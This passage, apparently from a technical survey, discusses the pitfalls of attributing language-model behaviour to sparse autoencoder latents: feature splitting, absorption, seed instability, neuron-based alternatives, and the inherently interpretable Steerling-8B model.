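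The simplest check for splitting is to add up the scores of latents with related meanings or similar decoder directions. Repeating the attribution with a smaller dictionary also helps. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a more formal test based on the first letters of words. Researchers find the latent that best detects a letter, then add more latents to the detector. If this raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count the letter as split. None of the studies described here measures how much splitting changes an attribution ranking.

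### General latents with gaps

In absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because a latent for that word fires instead.

Training can favor a dictionary in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs that have the general property. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, considers a general property with direction w₁ and a specific one with direction w₂. The specific property never occurs without the general one, so the activation h is 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. The two directions have length one and are at right angles. A dictionary with decoder directions w₁ and w₂ reconstructs all three cases perfectly, but on w₁ + w₂ both latents fire at 1, for a total activation of 2. If the specific latent's decoder direction is instead (w₁ + w₂)/√2, and the general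 latent's encoder computes w₁ · h − w₂ · h, the general latent still fires at 1 on w₁ but is zero on w₁ + w₂, where the specific latent fires alone at √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty is lower because the total activation is lower.

If later layers use only the general property and raise the target's logit by 3 per unit of w₁, then for the activation w₁ + w₂ the first dictionary gives the general latent a score of 3 and the specific latent a score of 0. The second dictionary reverses these scores. Both attributions are correct, since ablating the specific latent in the second dictionary would lower the logit by 3. But an analyst who reads the label "short" would conclude that the model relied on information specific to that word, when it used the same first-letter information as for every other word.

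The survey reports a similar case. Removing a latent that fires on "short" lowered the correct letter's logit by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the experimenters removed the direction of a linear probe for the letter from that latent before removing the latent itself. This is good evidence, but only for one latent in one dictionary. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35% and increased with both width and sparsity, so using a larger dictionary does not fix the problem. The rates depend on probe directions, which may differ from the directions the model uses.

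To find absorption, analysts can look for inputs where a linear probe detects the concept, the general latent is inactive, and another active latent points along the probe's direction. According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), the original method confirmed such cases by ablation, while a later one calculates how much the suspected latent contributes to the probe's output. The later method gives more consistent results across layers, but it can't show that the model uses the information, so an ablation is still worth running.

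### Words that start with E

A published case study of Gemma 2B shows how an average ranking can miss the most important latent on particular prompts. Each prompt gives the first letters of a few words and then asks for the first letter of a word that begins with E, such as "Elephant". The output measure is the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. The researchers used a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for the residual stream at layer 5 and scored the latents by activation times gradient.

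Two latents had average scores over 5,000 prompts that were about ten times as high as any other latent's. A small set chosen from this ranking would contain only those two, with everything else held at its mean. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a latent outside this set had the highest score.

The decoder directions in the case study don't fit absorption, though it is an obvious possible cause. In the two-property example above, the specific latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general one's. In the case study, the leading latent on the problem prompts had a similarity above 0.025 with either of the two main latents in only 6% of cases. Nearly a quarter of all latents in the dictionary exceed that threshold, about as many as one would expect of random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions.

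The two main latents might point somewhat away from the direction that later layers read. Another latent could then have absorbed that direction without resembling either of them, which a comparison with a linear probe for E would reveal. The researchers also suggest that the other latents might be backups. They did not ablate any latents to check, and a single gradient predicted the effects of ablations poorly at similar depths in Gemma-1 2B. Their definition of failure is also broad, since a main latent may still contribute a lot on a prompt where another one scores higher. Anyone who relies on an average ranking should still count how often its top latents also rank highest on individual prompts.

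### Different seeds, different latents

Changing only a dictionary's random initial weights changes which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that dictionaries of 131,000 latents for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents across seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as a complete list of the features the model uses.

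*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compares 96 dictionaries trained on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order. It counts two latents as the same if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

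The unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones and were more likely to respond to fragments of words. Removing randomly chosen unstable latents affected the model's average next-token loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. This suggests that instability has little effect on rankings averaged over ordinary text, but an unstable latent for a rare word fragment could still rank high on a prompt that contains the fragment.

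Unstable latents from different seeds also span much the same region of activation space, which suggests that each dictionary divides a shared region differently. The table shows how this can change an attribution, using two hypothetical dictionaries that describe the same part of one activation. The second dictionary's directions are the first's rotated by 45 degrees.

| Dictionary | Latent | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
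|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| First | B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second | C | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | D | 1.41 | 0.71 | +1.0 |

An analyst using the first dictionary would report a promoter and a suppressor, while one using the second would report a promoter and a latent that has no effect. The total is +1.0 in both cases, so the score for the whole group is more trustworthy than the scores of its members.

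The most direct check is to train a second dictionary with a different seed and see which latents recur. Interpretability scores can't replace this check, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionaries for a GPT-2 with random weights could also score high, although few of their latents were stable across seeds. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of dictionary matters more. Dictionaries that keep the 64 highest activations on each token explained 89% of the variance. A ReLU dictionary with about as many active latents explained 83%, but almost none of its latents were unstable. Stability doesn't rule out the other errors, such as absorption, which could recur in every dictionary because the sparsity penalty is the same for every seed.

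### Neurons as the alternative

Neurons are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. The usual objection is that explanations need too many neurons. Marks and colleagues, for example, needed about 1,500 to preserve half of Pythia's performance on verb agreement. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that such comparisons between neurons and latents had used the wrong neurons and a weak attribution method.

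Earlier work had mostly used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's activation before the MLP's output weights. On the verb-agreement task in Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100. Neurons still did somewhat worse than latents when the researchers ranked both by integrated gradients, but switching to RelP closed the gap. According to the abstract, around 100 neurons control the behaviour, though the nearly complete set described earlier had about 200. The latents' sets could also include reconstruction errors, which again gave latents an advantage in the comparison. Neurons also did well when the attribution used single sentences instead of matched pairs, and tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the conclusion.

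The researchers also traced how the model outputs the capital of the state containing Dallas. Attribution selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except one. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, changed the top answer to the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single neuron could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

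The main argument for learned latents is that people can read them. Marks and colleagues found that crowdworkers rated latents as significantly more interpretable than neurons. But they used "neuron" for any single coordinate of the activations, including the mixed output coordinates that Arora and colleagues reject, so the ratings may underestimate how readable MLP neurons are. Arora and colleagues nonetheless concede that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. It has even more connections, and about 100,000 of them were needed to exceed 80% faithfulness.

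Latents may also be better suited than neurons to averaging over prompts and tokens, if each latent keeps the same meaning throughout. When a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, its average score mixes unrelated functions. None of these studies tests whether latents have this advantage in practice. Arora and colleagues averaged neuron scores over 300 sentence pairs without trouble, but those sentences follow fixed templates, so a neuron is unlikely to serve several functions across them.

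### Building the latents into the model

One can also avoid a separate dictionary by training the model to use labelled latents from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe such a model, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. They call an attribution faithful if it predicts the effects of a specified family of interventions to within a specified tolerance, and if training prepared the model for the states those interventions create. The second condition excludes ablations that put the model in a state it never learned to handle.

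Just before the unembedding, Steerling splits its final vector into three parts:

h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ qⱼQⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the activation of one of more than 33,000 known concepts and Kᵢ is its direction. The q terms are for unlabelled concepts, of which there are three times as many, and ε is the remainder. An automatic system labelled the training text with the known concepts, and training penalises the model for failing to detect them. Each known concept adds kᵢ(Kᵢ · uₜ) to the logit of token t. Because no later layer can alter this effect, removing the concept subtracts exactly this amount from the logit, as long as ε keeps its old value.

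A dictionary on the final vector of an ordinary model would permit nearly the same calculation. Steerling's advantage is that it was trained on altered values, since its training sometimes drops ε and sometimes replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones. Its known concepts are also fixed in advance, so their labels don't depend on the seed. But a label can still be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. An attribution to that concept would be numerically right, but the label would be misleading. The calculation also doesn't explain how earlier layers activated the concept.

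The main drawbacks are the need to label more than a trillion tokens and some loss of performance. The concept module takes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. To isolate the module's effect on performance, the researchers trained smaller models with and without it and found what they describe as a small, fixed penalty. The smallest models are unrepresentative, however, because the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone.

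Steerling is designed around its latents but still has a reconstruction error, ε. Concepts supply about 88% of the logits' total magnitude, and ε supplies the rest. The 88% includes unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could interpret. The researchers tried removing ε, but performance suffered enough that they kept it.

A test of steering towards the end of pretraining used 72 concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality, and the last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores.

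| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Steering made the model express the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it reduced the quality of the text, and about a third of the concepts did not activate at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which had not included steering, so these interventions failed their own second condition. They added a steering phase to the next stage of training. None of the four interpretability measures they tracked as models grew compares the predicted effects of interventions with the measured ones, so the case for exact attribution rests mainly on the algebra of the last layer.
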